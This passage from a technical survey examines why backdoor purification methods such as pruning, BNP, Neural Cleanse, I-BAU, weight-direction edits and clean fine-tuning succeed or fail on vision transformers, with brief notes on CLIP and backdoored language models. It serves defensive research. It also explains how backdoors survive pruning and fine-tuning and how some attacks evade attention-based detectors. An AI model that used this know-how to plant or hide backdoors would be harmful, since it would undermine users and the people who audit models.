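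Each W is a matrix of weights, and σ is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Channels in the same layer share every factor except the first, so the defender only has to compare σ(W_k^(l)). CLP removes a channel if its value is more than u standard deviations above the layer's average, where u is the method's only setting. In a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, most of the channels that reacted extremely strongly to the trigger also had abnormally high bounds.

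This chain of factors doesn't carry over neatly to a transformer. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over unrestricted inputs. A finite bound exists for real images because their pixel values are limited, but it isn't a simple product of weight norms. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* notes that detection schemes based on channel Lipschitzness don't translate directly to these models.

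A defender could still compute the norm of each neuron's weights in a transformer and rank the neurons within a layer, but the ranking would lack the original justification. That justification was already approximate. The formula treats the network as a plain chain of layers, although a ResNet has shortcut connections, and Zheng and colleagues replace the true spectral norm of a convolution with an approximation that takes less compute. The original experiments on a ResNet don't show whether large norms mark backdoor neurons in a transformer, so that has to be tested separately. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* proposes a different test that uses only the weights and does detect backdoors in transformers, specifically those planted by WaNet and by BPP, an attack that reduces the number of colors in an image.

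### What a batch normalization layer remembers

Wu and colleagues say that ANP, EP and BNP all need information from batch normalization layers, although only BNP depends on batch normalization in principle. Most convolutional networks in this literature have these layers, unlike standard vision transformers. This difference could explain why these methods fail to transfer.

Batch normalization rescales each channel of a layer's output:

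y = γ (x − μ) / √(v + c) + β

During training, μ and v are the channel's mean and variance over the current batch of images, and c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The layer also keeps running averages of μ and v, which stay fixed and replace them after training. The saved checkpoint therefore holds four numbers per channel: a learned scale γ, a learned shift β, the running mean and the running variance. The running mean and variance summarize the training data, including any poisoned images.

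BNP uses this summary to find backdoor neurons. Zheng, Tang and colleagues, in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (2022), studied pre-activations, the values that reach a neuron just before its activation function. They assume that in an ordinary neuron clean and poisoned images produce nearly the same bell curve, while in a backdoor neuron they produce two separate ones:

(1 − ρ) N(μ_clean, σ²_clean) + ρ N(μ_poisoned, σ²_poisoned)

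N(μ, σ²) is a bell curve with the given mean and variance, and ρ is the poisoning rate. The running averages of a backdoor neuron describe the whole mixture. The defender runs clean images through the network, calculates their mean μ and standard deviation σ for each neuron, and compares these with the stored mean μ̃ and standard deviation σ̃ using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

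D = ln(σ̃/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ̃)²) / (2σ̃²) − 1/2

BNP removes neurons with a large D. Suppose clean images give a neuron a mean of 0 and poisoned images a mean of 5, each with a variance of 1. If the attacker poisoned 10% of the training data, the stored mean is 0.5 and the stored variance is 3.25, so D is about 0.28. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the stored values are 0.05 and 1.25, and D is about 0.012. An ordinary neuron has a D of zero in theory, but its measured D will be above zero because a small sample of clean images never matches the stored values exactly. BNP may therefore miss a backdoor when little of the training data is poisoned, even in a ResNet.

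Layer normalization, which transformers use, has almost the same formula, but it calculates μ and v from the entries of a single patch's vector, afresh for every patch of every image. It stores γ and β but no running averages. A transformer checkpoint therefore has no record of the training data's statistics for BNP to compare with those of clean images, and no choice of settings can supply one.

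The running averages are missing because of the type of normalization, not because of attention. ConvNeXt-tiny, a convolutional network in BackdoorBench, also uses layer normalization and lacks them. A ResNet has running averages, but they can be uninformative. If an attacker edits its weights directly, without further training, the averages don't change and so contain no trace of poisoned images.

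ANP depends much less on batch normalization. If ANP multiplies a neuron's weights and bias by 1 + ε, the mean and standard deviation of its output over the batch grow by the same factor, so normalization cancels the change. *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking* (Chai and Chen, 2022) also describes this cancellation. Wu and Wang avoid it by perturbing and masking γ and β. The layers in a transformer that most resemble ordinary neurons have no normalization between their weights and the activation function, so ANP's original formula works there unchanged. A program that looks only for batch normalization layers would find nothing to prune in a transformer, but that is a limitation of the program, not of ANP.

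EP doesn't need the stored statistics either. The defender passes the poisoned training data through the network, rescales each neuron's pre-activations to unit variance, and calculates their differential entropy, −∫ p(z) ln p(z) dz, where p is the density of the pre-activations. The normal distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution with variance 1, about 1.42. A mixture of two separate normal distributions has lower entropy, so EP removes the neurons with the lowest entropy. EP requires the poisoned training set, so someone who has only downloaded a checkpoint can't use it, whatever the architecture.

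### Pruning the MLPs of a vision transformer

Each block of a transformer contains an attention layer and a small two-layer network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each patch's vector separately. The MLP neurons are the obvious counterpart to convolutional channels. A ViT-B/16 has 3,072 hidden MLP neurons in each of its 12 blocks, or 36,864 in total, so a mask for every neuron is still practical.

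In *PASTA*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) adapted fine-pruning and ANP to these neurons and tested both methods only against their own attack, which uses a faint trigger the size of one patch that works anywhere in the image. They tested ANP on ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, using CIFAR-10, and removed neurons in steps of 5% in the order given by the masks. Removing 10% of the neurons cut clean accuracy to 27.6%, while ASR dropped by only 10.6%. Removing 20% brought ASR to zero, but only because the whole network had stopped working, with clean accuracy at 10%, the same as random guessing.

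Fine-pruning gave a similar result, with clean accuracy in most cases falling faster than ASR as more neurons were removed. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, ASR eventually reached zero, but accuracy also fell. On a subset of ImageNet, accuracy ended near zero while ASR remained high, and ASR rose after the first 70% of neurons were removed.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues suggest that the same neurons support both normal classification and the backdoor, so removing one damages the other. That would violate fine-pruning's central assumption. But the pruning-aware attack of 2018 produced the same pattern on a convolutional face recognizer, where accuracy collapsed before the attack stopped working. A carefully optimized backdoor can apparently share neurons with normal behavior in both transformers and convolutional networks. Without results for a simple BadNets backdoor on the same transformer,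 it isn't clear whether the transformer or the attack caused the overlap.

The speed of ANP's collapse also suggests that it prunes the wrong neurons. Dunnett and colleagues cite earlier research in which vision transformers still performed well after heavy pruning, so a transformer that loses most of its accuracy with 10% of its MLP neurons has probably lost some of its most useful ones. ANP looks for the neurons whose perturbation does the most damage on clean images. In a network where the backdoor neurons don't stand out, those may be the neurons that matter most to the network overall. Running ANP on an unpoisoned transformer would show whether it does the same damage there. The fine-pruning test is also limited because Liu, Qiao and colleagues report results after pruning and mention no subsequent fine-tuning, the step that defeated the pruning-aware attack in the original experiments.

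Pruning did work on a transformer in a small experiment by Dunnett and colleagues. Their method, Invertible Masking using Selection (IMS), learns a mask that should preserve normal classification and an inverse mask that should destroy it while leaving the backdoor intact. Components necessary for both behaviors stay in the network under either mask. IMS then searches for changes to clean images that alter the full network's prediction and have the same effect when only the inverse mask is active. Such a change probably activates the backdoor, so it can substitute for the unknown trigger. IMS then adjusts the mask until the network classifies the altered images correctly.

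For the transformer, a ViT-B/16 trained on GTSRB traffic signs with 10% of the data poisoned, they masked embedding dimensions, the individual entries of the patch vectors, in each block. The median ASR results were:

| Attack | 2 trusted images per class | 10 per class | 100 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.2% | 6.9% | 4.9% |
| BPP | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Input-Aware | 67.4% | 73.4% | 67.3% |

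The relative loss of clean accuracy was at most 4%. The method needed only two images per class, 86 in total, to remove the BadNets and BPP backdoors. It mostly failed against Input-Aware, whose trigger changes with each image, but fine-tuning and distillation had also failed against that attack on small convolutional networks.

Dunnett and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they cover only three attacks on one dataset. Still, they show that pruning can sometimes remove backdoors from vision transformers. The two studies differed in pruning method, network size, dataset, attacks and the parts of the network removed, so it's unclear which of these explains their different results. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* argues on theoretical grounds that searching for backdoor neurons is less principled in transformers, because the features a model uses don't necessarily line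 up with individual neurons.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger inversion makes fewer demands on a network's internal structure, because it works through inputs and outputs. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), search for a small patch that sends images of every kind to one class. The candidate trigger has a pattern p and a mask m, which determines how much of each pixel the pattern replaces:

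x′ = (1 − m)⊙x + m⊙p

For each class t, the defender finds the mask and pattern that minimize

average of L(f(x′), t) + λ‖m‖₁

over the trusted images. The first term is the classification loss, which is low when the network f assigns the altered images to class t. The second is the total size of the mask, and λ determines how strongly the search favors small masks.

Every class has some mask that works, since covering the whole image with a picture of a stop sign will make a network classify it as a stop sign. Neural Cleanse assumes that the attacker's target class needs a much smaller mask than the others. It divides the distance between each class's mask size and the median by the typical deviation, and treats the model as suspicious if this anomaly index exceeds 2. To remove the backdoor, the defender fine-tunes the model on trusted images that have the reconstructed trigger added but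 keep their correct labels.

Neural Cleanse does not require convolution. In experiments by Gu, Javidi and colleagues, it removed a TrojanNN backdoor more successfully from the transformer than from the ResNet. When Liu, Qiao and colleagues ran it on ViT-Tiny models trained on a subset of ImageNet, the anomaly index was 7.05 for BadNets and well above the threshold of 2 for two other attacks. The index stayed below the threshold for four others, including WaNet and LIRA, which alter the whole image, and for the *PASTA* attack. Neural Cleanse assumes that a trigger is a small patch, and a warp has none, so these misses would be expected on any architecture.

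The number of classes is a bigger obstacle because it multiplies the computation required. Neural Cleanse runs a separate optimization for each class, so a model with 1,000 classes needs 100 times as many searches as a model with 10. If one search takes a minute, the total rises from 10 minutes to almost 17 hours. Each search may also be slower, because a mask for a 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet picture has 49 times as many entries as one for a 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 image, and large models take longer to run. The searches are independent, so a defender with enough computers can run them in parallel.

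The number of searches grows faster with the number of classes when a backdoor affects only one class of images. Suppose a trigger makes the network classify stop signs as speed-limit signs but has no effect on other images. A search that averages over images of every class may miss this trigger, because no small patch makes the network assign all of them to the target class. The defender would have to search every ordered pair of classes, which means 90 searches for 10 classes and 999,000 for 1,000.

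More classes also make false alarms more likely. If we roughly assume that a clean model's mask sizes follow a bell curve and that the anomaly index counts standard deviations, about 2.3% of classes will have a mask small enough to cross the threshold by chance. At least one false alarm will then occur in about a fifth of clean 10-class models and in practically every clean 1,000-class model, where the average is 23. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but could miss weaker backdoors. Tests on CIFAR-10 wouldn't reveal this tuning problem because the dataset has only 10 classes.

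I-BAU avoids the class-by-class search. *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (2021) formulates purification as a contest between a perturbation and the network's weights:

min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of average of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y is an image's correct label, and δ is a single change, of size at most C, that the algorithm adds to every trusted image. The algorithm first searches for the δ that causes the most errors. It then updates the weights so that the network gives correct labels despite δ, and repeats both steps. The "implicit hypergradient" in the title is a way of calculating the weight update that accounts for how the most harmful δ changes with the weights.

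I-BAU's formula doesn't include a target class, so the number of searches is the same for 10 classes and 1,000. In the original evaluation, I-BAU worked against all eleven attacks, could work with 100 clean examples, and took an average of 7.35 seconds when there was one trigger and one target. Its collapse on ImageNet therefore can't be due to extra searches, and the number of classes can't explain its collapse on a CIFAR-10 transformer, since CIFAR-10 has only 10 classes.

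I-BAU assumes that some shared change within the size limit C will expose the backdoor, and that a short search can find it. The weight update also relies on the search getting close to the most harmful δ. If the search stops too early on a transformer, the update could push the weights in the wrong direction. This is a plausible explanation for the damage, but the comparisons on ViT-B/16 didn't test it. Wu and colleagues found that changing one of I-BAU's main settings had little effect on ASR or clean accuracy, but they tested this only on PreAct-ResNet18. The success of BI-BAU on CLIP's image encoder suggests that the general approach can work on a transformer and that the problem is I-BAU's procedure or settings.

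Both methods face a more basic problem when a model has no fixed classes. Neural Cleanse needs a list of possible targets, but a contrastive encoder such as CLIP produces a vector, which an attacker can steer in any direction. The defender can write a list of captions and treat each as a class, but the search will then cover only targets that resemble something on the list. The choice of captions also affects the anomaly index, which depends on their median mask size. For a language model, the target may be any text. Such a model reads and writes in units called tokens, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ possible outputs just ten tokens long. The mask is also hard to apply to text, because a word can't be 30% replaced by another word the way a pixel can.

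I-BAU needs only a loss that measures errors on trusted examples, so it is easier to adapt to other kinds of models. For CLIP, the loss could measure how badly an altered photograph matches its caption. But the defender must still decide which outputs count as errors. The correct labels determine this for a classifier, whereas a language model may have many acceptable answers to the same prompt, and it is hard to define a harmful perturbation without some idea of what the attacker wants the model to write.

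## How a transformer represents a trigger

In some experiments, pruning ruined a transformer's accuracy before it disabled the backdoor. A common explanation is that transformers hold triggers in a "distributed" form. *Pruning and Malicious Injection* (2025), for example, claims that attention spreads a representation across many neurons, layers and heads (the parallel attention operations in a layer, each with its own weights), so removing single neurons has little effect.

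Calling a backdoor "distributed" can mean that it involves many image tokens, many layers or many neurons. A backdoor that is spread out in one of these senses can be compact in another.

### Tokens, layers and neurons

A vision transformer represents each patch of an image as a vector called a token. A BadNets square may fall within a single patch, while a blended picture or a warp changes all of them. The number of tokens a trigger affects therefore depends on which trigger the attacker chooses, and the same trigger would cover just as much of the image in a ResNet.

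How many layers a backdoor involves also seems to depend on the trigger. *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits the model's output vector into the contributions of individual patches, heads and MLPs. Small patch triggers mainly changed the contributions of attention heads in the last layer, though some heads in that layer kept their normal roles, such as representing color or location. Triggers that covered the whole image mainly changed the contributions of MLPs in several late layers.

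Text models can also concentrate a trigger in a few attention heads. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured how strongly heads focus on trigger words in backdoored versions of BERT, an early transformer for text. In the top 1% of heads, the average focus was 0.89 on trigger words and 0.08 on other words. Attention looked normal when the text had no trigger.

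Most of the evidence that backdoors involve many neurons comes from pruning. *BadPatches* (2025) tested fine-pruning on vision models with a mixture-of-experts design, in which a router sends each token to only some of several MLPs. Pruning alone lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by at most 2.4%. Fine-tuning afterward reduced ASR to 3.8% for an ordinary attack, but only to 31.4% for an attack designed around the router.

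*Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023) reports a similar problem in a model that classifies rows of a table. The backdoor stopped working only after the researchers pruned half of the output neurons in the feed-forward (MLP) layers. Accuracy declined steadily during pruning, but the attack success rate (ASR) began to fall only after about 20% of the neurons were gone. The convolutional networks in the original fine-pruning experiments kept most of their accuracy despite losing a larger share of a layer's neurons.

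These results suggest that ranking neurons by their activity doesn't isolate the backdoor, but the backdoor may still be simple. A signal can be one fixed pattern across every neuron, which a defender who knew the pattern could remove with a simple edit.

### One direction in the residual stream

A transformer keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each attention layer and MLP reads from this vector and adds its output to it. In a ViT-B/16 the vector has 768 entries. Besides one token per image patch, the model has a classification token, usually written [CLS]. This token collects information from the whole image, and the last layer predicts the class from its vector.

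*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* tests whether a single pattern in the residual stream controls a backdoor. The researchers knew each trigger, so they could make pairs of images that differed only in whether the trigger was present. For each layer l, they averaged the difference in activations over many pairs:

r_l = average of [h_l(x with trigger) − h_l(x)]

Here h_l(x) stands for the activations that image x produces at layer l. Averaging cancels most effects specific to one image and keeps what the trigger consistently adds. The researchers call the resulting vector the backdoor direction. They calculated one version from the classification token alone and another from all tokens joined into one long vector.

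To test whether this direction influences the prediction or is only a side effect of the trigger, the researchers added r_l to the activations of clean images and subtracted it from those of triggered images while the model ran, a technique called steering. They steered at the layer where the combined effect rose most from the previous layer. Adding the classification-token version made the models assign 67.6% of clean images to the attacker's class, and adding the all-token version raised this to 93.7%. Without steering, the models labeled 2.1% of triggered images correctly. Subtracting the classification-token version raised this to 21.3%, and subtracting the all-token version raised it to 53.8%.

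The researchers then removed the direction from the weights:

W_new = W − r rᵀ W

W is a matrix whose output is added to the residual stream, and r is the backdoor direction scaled to length 1. If a layer used to add Wz for an input z, it now adds Wz − r(r·Wz), which is Wz without its component along r. The edit, which involved no training, changed the initial embedding layer and the output matrices of every attention layer and MLP, so none of these matrices could add a component along r to the residual stream.

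They applied it to public ViT-B/16 models from BackdoorBench. The averages below cover the 33 models whose attack success rate was at least 90% before the edit.

| Dataset | Models | ASR, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after | Recovered accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6% → 0.3% | 95.4% → 93.9% | 2.3% → 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9% → 15.9% | 78.6% → 78.0% | 2.6% → 51.4% |
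| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0% → 1.3% | 70.7% → 70.4% | 0.8% → 56.4% |
| All | 33 | 97.7% → 6.7% | 82.8% → 82.0% | 2.1% → 64.7% |

The exception was Blended on CIFAR-100, where ASR fell only from 99.5% to 53.9% with 5% of the training data poisoned. For every other attack, ASR ended below 5%. The edit worked against Blended on CIFAR-10, so the type of trigger can't be the whole explanation.

Recovered accuracy stayed well below clean accuracy. The researchers attribute at least part of this gap to the trigger, which distorts the image and can make it harder to classify even for a model without a backdoor.

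The edit probably worked better than steering because it adapts to each image. Steering subtracts a fixed amount at one layer. If an image's trigger signal is stronger than average, some of it remains, and later layers can copy more trigger information from other tokens. The edit removes the component along r, whatever its size, from every layer's output. Steering was also used at an untuned strength.

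### A two-neuron example

Suppose the residual stream had only two entries, or neurons, and the backdoor direction were the unit vector r = (0.6, 0.8). The trigger adds (3, 4), which is 5 units along r, and an ordinary visual feature adds (4, −3).

The edit first measures how much of each signal lies along r, then subtracts that part:

- For the trigger, r·(3, 4) = 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. Subtracting 5r leaves (0, 0).
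- For the clean feature, r·(4, −3) = 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. The signal remains (4, −3).

Pruning can't do this because the trigger, though fully described by the single direction r, is spread over both neurons. Deleting the first neuron turns the trigger signal into (0, 4), which leaves 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 of the original 5 units along r. It also turns the clean signal into (0, −3), reducing its length from 5 to 3. Deleting the second neuron instead leaves 1.8 units of the trigger and shortens the clean signal to 4. Deleting both neurons removes the trigger and the clean signal.

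With 768 entries, the effect of pruning can depend heavily on how the trigger signal is spread across r. The share of the signal that survives along r is the sum of r_i² over the remaining entries. If all the entries were equally large, deleting one would remove about 0.13% of the signal, and a defender would have to delete half of them to halve it. If a few entries were much larger than the rest, pruning those few could be enough to halve it.

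Layers read and write the residual stream through matrices, which can combine its entries in any proportions, so there is reason to expect that a feature's direction won't line up with a single entry. Inside an MLP, the activation function acts on each hidden neuron separately, which makes a feature more likely to line up with a single hidden neuron than with a single residual stream entry. This argument alone therefore doesn't rule out pruning MLP neurons.

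Dunnett and colleagues removed BadNets and BPP backdoors from a vision transformer by masking embedding dimensions, which are the entries of the residual stream. For this test they dropped a penalty meant to prevent excessive pruning, so the masks may have removed many entries that each held a little of the backdoor, or a few that held most of it. The published ASR and accuracy figures are consistent with either possibility.

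The example also assumes that the clean feature is at right angles to the trigger. A clean signal of (5, 0) would have 3 units along r, and the edit would change it to (3.2, −2.4), reducing its length from 5 to 4. This overlap is especially likely for the attacker's target class, because a trigger that makes a model predict "speed limit" may produce some of the same activity as a real speed-limit sign.

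This seems to have happened in some of the BackdoorBench models. The appendix of *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* reports recall, the share of a class's images that the model classifies correctly, evidently for the target class. In the CIFAR-100 model with a TrojanNN backdoor and 5% poisoning, recall fell from 90% to zero, while overall clean accuracy fell only from 83.1% to 81.6%. For BPP, recall fell from 73% to 38%. A model that never predicts the target class has an ASR of zero, so in the TrojanNN model the edit may have erased the class along with the trigger.

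Other models give stronger evidence that a trigger can have its own direction, because the edit separated the trigger from the class much better there. On Tiny ImageNet with 10% poisoning, the edit lowered TrojanNN's ASR from 99.8% to 0.8%, while recall fell only from 92% to 88%. For SSBA, an attack that hides a different faint pattern in each image, ASR fell from 99.3% to 0.1% and recall from 94% to 90%.

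The evidence is less clear for language models. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling single heads in key layers of the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lowered ASR by 38% to 60%. But a LessWrong post, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, reports that disabling 32 heads in another backdoored copy of the model still left its ASR at 74%. Subtracting a single vector lowered that copy's ASR by 75%, but the improvement was 28% when only good answers counted as recovery, because the model often gave a differently worded refusal or a poor answer.

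### When the trigger reaches the classification token

A trigger can change the prediction only if its effect reaches the classification token. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* estimates when this happens by steering at each layer in turn. Adding the classification-token direction in early layers did almost nothing. The effect then rose sharply over two or three layers, which differed between attacks.

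Subtle triggers generally arrived in earlier layers. For SSBA, the rise began around layer 5 or 6 of 12 on all three datasets and at both of the higher poisoning rates. WaNet's warp also arrived in the middle layers, while the BadNets patch arrived only in the last few. The same difference between WaNet and BadNets appeared in DeiT-S and Swin-S, two other vision transformers fine-tuned on poisoned Tiny ImageNet data. Swin-S has no classification token, so the measurement there used the average of all its tokens.

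Steering all tokens together, by contrast, worked from the earliest layers for triggers that look the same in every image, such as BadNets, TrojanNN and Blended. In those layers the model has not yet moved the trigger information between tokens, so each part of the trigger is still represented separately at its own position. The Blended trigger, for example, was a picture of Hello Kitty, and a patch containing an ear needs a different detector from one containing a bow. A fixed vector was less effective in the early layers for WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware, whose pixel changes vary from image to image.

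The researchers suggest that a warp or a faint pattern appears early because the model can detect it in each token separately, while a patch or a fixed picture appears later because detecting it depends on position. This explanation fits the steering results, but the experiments didn't isolate the cause.

The timing also helps explain the weight-based test from the same study. A subtle trigger influences the classification token early, so its backdoor may leave marks in the early layers' output weight matrices. For each class, the test multiplies the class's weight vector in the last layer by these matrices and adds up the unusually large values. A class is suspect if its total is far above the others. The test takes about a minute per model. It detected WaNet and BPP, gave borderline results for SSBA, and failed on TrojanNN, whose patch leaves no such mark in the early layers.

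### Why attention exposes patches better than image-wide triggers

Attention is the only operation in a standard vision transformer that moves information between tokens. If a trigger covers one patch out of 196, information about it can reach the classification token only through attention, either directly or by way of other tokens. Equal attention would give each patch a weight of about 0.5%, so a patch that decides the prediction will often receive much more. A trigger that warps the whole image leaves some evidence in every token. Attention can gather this evidence without favoring any region, and the MLPs can detect it in each token separately.

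*A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* (Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues) describes a defense that uses this property. The defense combines attention weights and gradients to map the regions that most influenced a prediction, covers the most influential one and runs the image again. Against a hidden-trigger attack, whose poisoned training images show no visible patch, it reduced ASR on ViT-Base from 61.4% to 16.4%. Accuracy on clean images of the class under attack fell from 77.4% to 73.2%. On a ResNet-50, with a map designed for convolutional networks, ASR rose from 34.8% to 37.2%.

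The same defense lowered WaNet's ASR on ViT-Base only from 41.8% to 36.0%, and covering a random region instead lowered it to 39.6%. Covering one region of a warped image leaves the warp intact everywhere else.

Subramanya and colleagues trained only the last layer on poisoned data and kept the attention layers from a clean pretrained model. Their results therefore apply to a backdoor in that last layer, and the map might behave differently if an attacker had also trained the attention layers. Attackers can train those layers to avoid suspicious attention patterns, and *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* cites two attacks designed to do so.

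Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, looked for triggers by altering an image in two ways and checking whether the prediction changed. PatchDrop removes random patches. This often breaks a patch trigger, but the transformer still recognizes most clean images, so a prediction that changes often is suspicious. PatchShuffle rearranges the patches. This scrambles the objects in a clean image, but an image-wide trigger survives in the pieces, so a prediction that rarely changes is suspicious.

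The defender repeats both tests several times and flags an image if either result crosses a threshold. On CIFAR-10, the method caught 90% of BadNets images on a vision transformer and wrongly flagged 0.5% of clean ones. Against ReFool, which adds a faint reflection to the whole image, it also caught 90% but wrongly flagged 17% of clean images. On Tiny ImageNet with BadNets, it wrongly flagged 35% of clean images, which makes it much less practical there.

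More recent work has found signs of image-wide triggers in attention itself. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DetectViT*, observed that a patch trigger pulls nearly all heads toward the same place. A blended trigger affects heads unevenly, so that some spread their attention over the whole image and others focus on a few patches. Their detector calculates two scores for each layer from the classification token's attention:

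- The first is the average similarity between the attention patterns of every pair of heads. A patch trigger makes it unusually high.
- The second is the variance, across heads, of the entropy −Σ a_i ln a_i, where a_i is the share of attention that patch i receives. Entropy is zero when a head looks at one patch and about 5.3 when it looks equally at 196. A blended trigger makes the variance unusually high.

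The detector takes each score's highest value over all layers and flags an image if either value is more than three standard deviations above the average for clean images. 64 to 128 clean images from an unrelated dataset are enough to set the thresholds. Against BadCLIP, a patch attack on CLIP, the detector caught every triggered image and wrongly flagged 0.17% of clean ones.

In principle, attention-based defenses can therefore work on triggers other than patches. But three of the four attacks that Huang and colleagues tested used patches and the fourth used a blended trigger, so the results don't show whether the detector would work on a warping trigger. These defenses also act on suspicious images and leave the backdoor in the weights, so someone who adapts the checkpoint or passes it on would still have a backdoored model.

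### Finding the direction without the trigger

The weight edit isn't a practical defense in this form because calculating r requires triggered images. A defender who had the trigger could use much simpler methods, such as training the model to ignore it. The paper presents the method as a way to study backdoors and says that practical use would require reconstructing the trigger first.

They tested whether an ordinary adversarial attack also finds the backdoor direction. Starting from clean images, they adjusted pixels step by step to cause a wrong prediction, changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. They then measured the cosine similarity between the resulting change in the classification token and the backdoor direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

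On CIFAR-100 with 10% poisoning, the altered images that ended up in the attacker's class had these average similarities at layer 6:

| Attack | Altered images that reached the attacker's class | Similarity to the backdoor direction |
|---|---|---|
| BPP | 1,327 of 3,200 | 0.80 |
| WaNet | 128 of 3,200 | 0.68 |
| BadNets | 243 of 3,200 | 0.05 |

The search therefore found something close to the real direction for the two subtle triggers. For BadNets, it reached the attacker's class along a different direction, probably because such small pixel changes can't reproduce a visible patch. Even for WaNet, only 4% of the altered images reached the attacker's class, and similar shares reached other classes, so a defender who didn't know the target would struggle to tell which changes to study. Methods like I-BAU, which rely on harmful changes of limited size, could also have difficulty with visible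 patches.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to large pretrained models. All the edited models were ViT-B/16 classifiers for datasets no larger than Tiny ImageNet. The averages also leave out models in which the attack worked less than 90% of the time, and these weaker backdoors may have less clear directions. One direction may not be enough for CLIP or a language model, whose outputs aren't limited to a fixed list of classes.

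The study also didn't apply the edit to ResNets. A ResNet's backdoor might follow a single direction across many channels too, in which case this representation wouldn't explain why purification fails more often on transformers. The results do weaken the claim that transformer backdoors are too diffuse to remove, because removing one direction was enough in most of the models tested. Finding that direction without the trigger is still an unsolved problem.

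## Why fine-tuning on clean data can leave a backdoor in place

Fine-tuning is the simplest purification method. The defender continues training the model on trusted data and doesn't have to find a trigger, a neuron or a direction. Fine-tuning removed some backdoors from small networks, but it left a TrojanNN backdoor in a ViT-B/16 at full strength. One explanation is that a model has little left to learn from trusted data it already classifies correctly.

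### Small errors, small updates

Training changes each weight according to its gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Classifiers normally use the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The gradient of this loss with respect to the logit of class k is

p_k − y_k

Here p_k is the predicted probability of class k, and y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.50 to the correct label of a stop-sign photograph. The loss is 0.69, and the gradient for the correct logit is −0.50. At a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.01 and the gradient is −0.01, fifty times smaller in magnitude.

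The gradients of all the network's weights depend on the differences between the model's predicted probabilities and the labels. In the last layer, for example, the gradient for the weight vector of class k is (p_k − y_k)h, where p_k is the predicted probability of class k, y_k is 1 if the image is labeled k and 0 otherwise, and h is the image's feature vector. If the model is nearly certain of the right answer on every trusted image, these differences are close to zero, and ordinary gradient descent hardly changes the weights, including those that produce the backdoor. The argument is weaker for optimizers such as Adam, which rescale small gradients.

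Wu and colleagues found some support for this in BackdoorBench. They fine-tuned small CIFAR-10 networks with a label-consistent backdoor, for which the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class. With 5% of the training set poisoned, the model classified 99% of the trusted images correctly before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning changed its neurons' activations little. With 10% poisoned, it classified only 92% correctly, and the activations changed much more. On 2,500 trusted images, that is 25 errors versus 200. Wu and colleagues suggest that this difference in fit may be why fine-tuning worked better at the higher poisoning rate.

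However, this attack is an unusual test case. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* that the attack's poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 can't exceed 10%. Each class makes up a tenth of the dataset, so at that rate the attacker has altered every image of the target class, and the model has been trained on no unaltered ones. Most of the 200 errors may therefore come from that class. Fine-tuning would then have to teach the model the target class almost from scratch, which could weaken its reliance on the trigger.

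In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a PreAct-ResNet18 containing a Blended backdoor for 100 epochs on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The attack success rate fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%. In the last convolutional layer, they found that the gradients were very small at the start of fine-tuning and that most neurons' weights changed only slightly. The neurons that reacted most to the trigger had no larger gradients than the others.

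Their results for ten attacks fit the same explanation. Fine-tuning brought ASR below 11% in five models and left it between 35% and 94% in the other five. The five models where it succeeded had the lowest clean test accuracy before purification, so they probably had the most left to learn. The pattern is only suggestive, because test accuracy isn't the same as fit to the trusted data, and the gap between the two groups was less than a tenth of a point.

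### Why larger updates may not help

The size of an update is only part of the problem. Let L_b be the loss for giving the attacker's label to triggered images, which is low while the backdoor works. If g_b is the gradient of L_b and g_c is the gradient of the loss on trusted data, a small fine-tuning step with learning rate η changes L_b by about

−η (g_b · g_c)

If the two gradients are perpendicular, the step has almost no effect on the backdoor, however large g_c is. If they point in similar directions, clean training strengthens the backdoor. The step weakens the backdoor only if the gradients are opposed, and the clean loss doesn't ensure this because the trusted data contain no triggers.

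*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) fine-tuned models on all the available clean images to test whether backdoors survive because there is too little data. The models still tended to stay in what the paper calls a "backdoor region", where L_b is low.

*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that enough fine-tuning on clean data from the original distribution removes a backdoor if the loss is strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point). A higher initial learning rate speeds up the removal. Neural networks don't have such a loss. Many different settings of their weights classify the trusted data equally well, and some of them include the backdoor.

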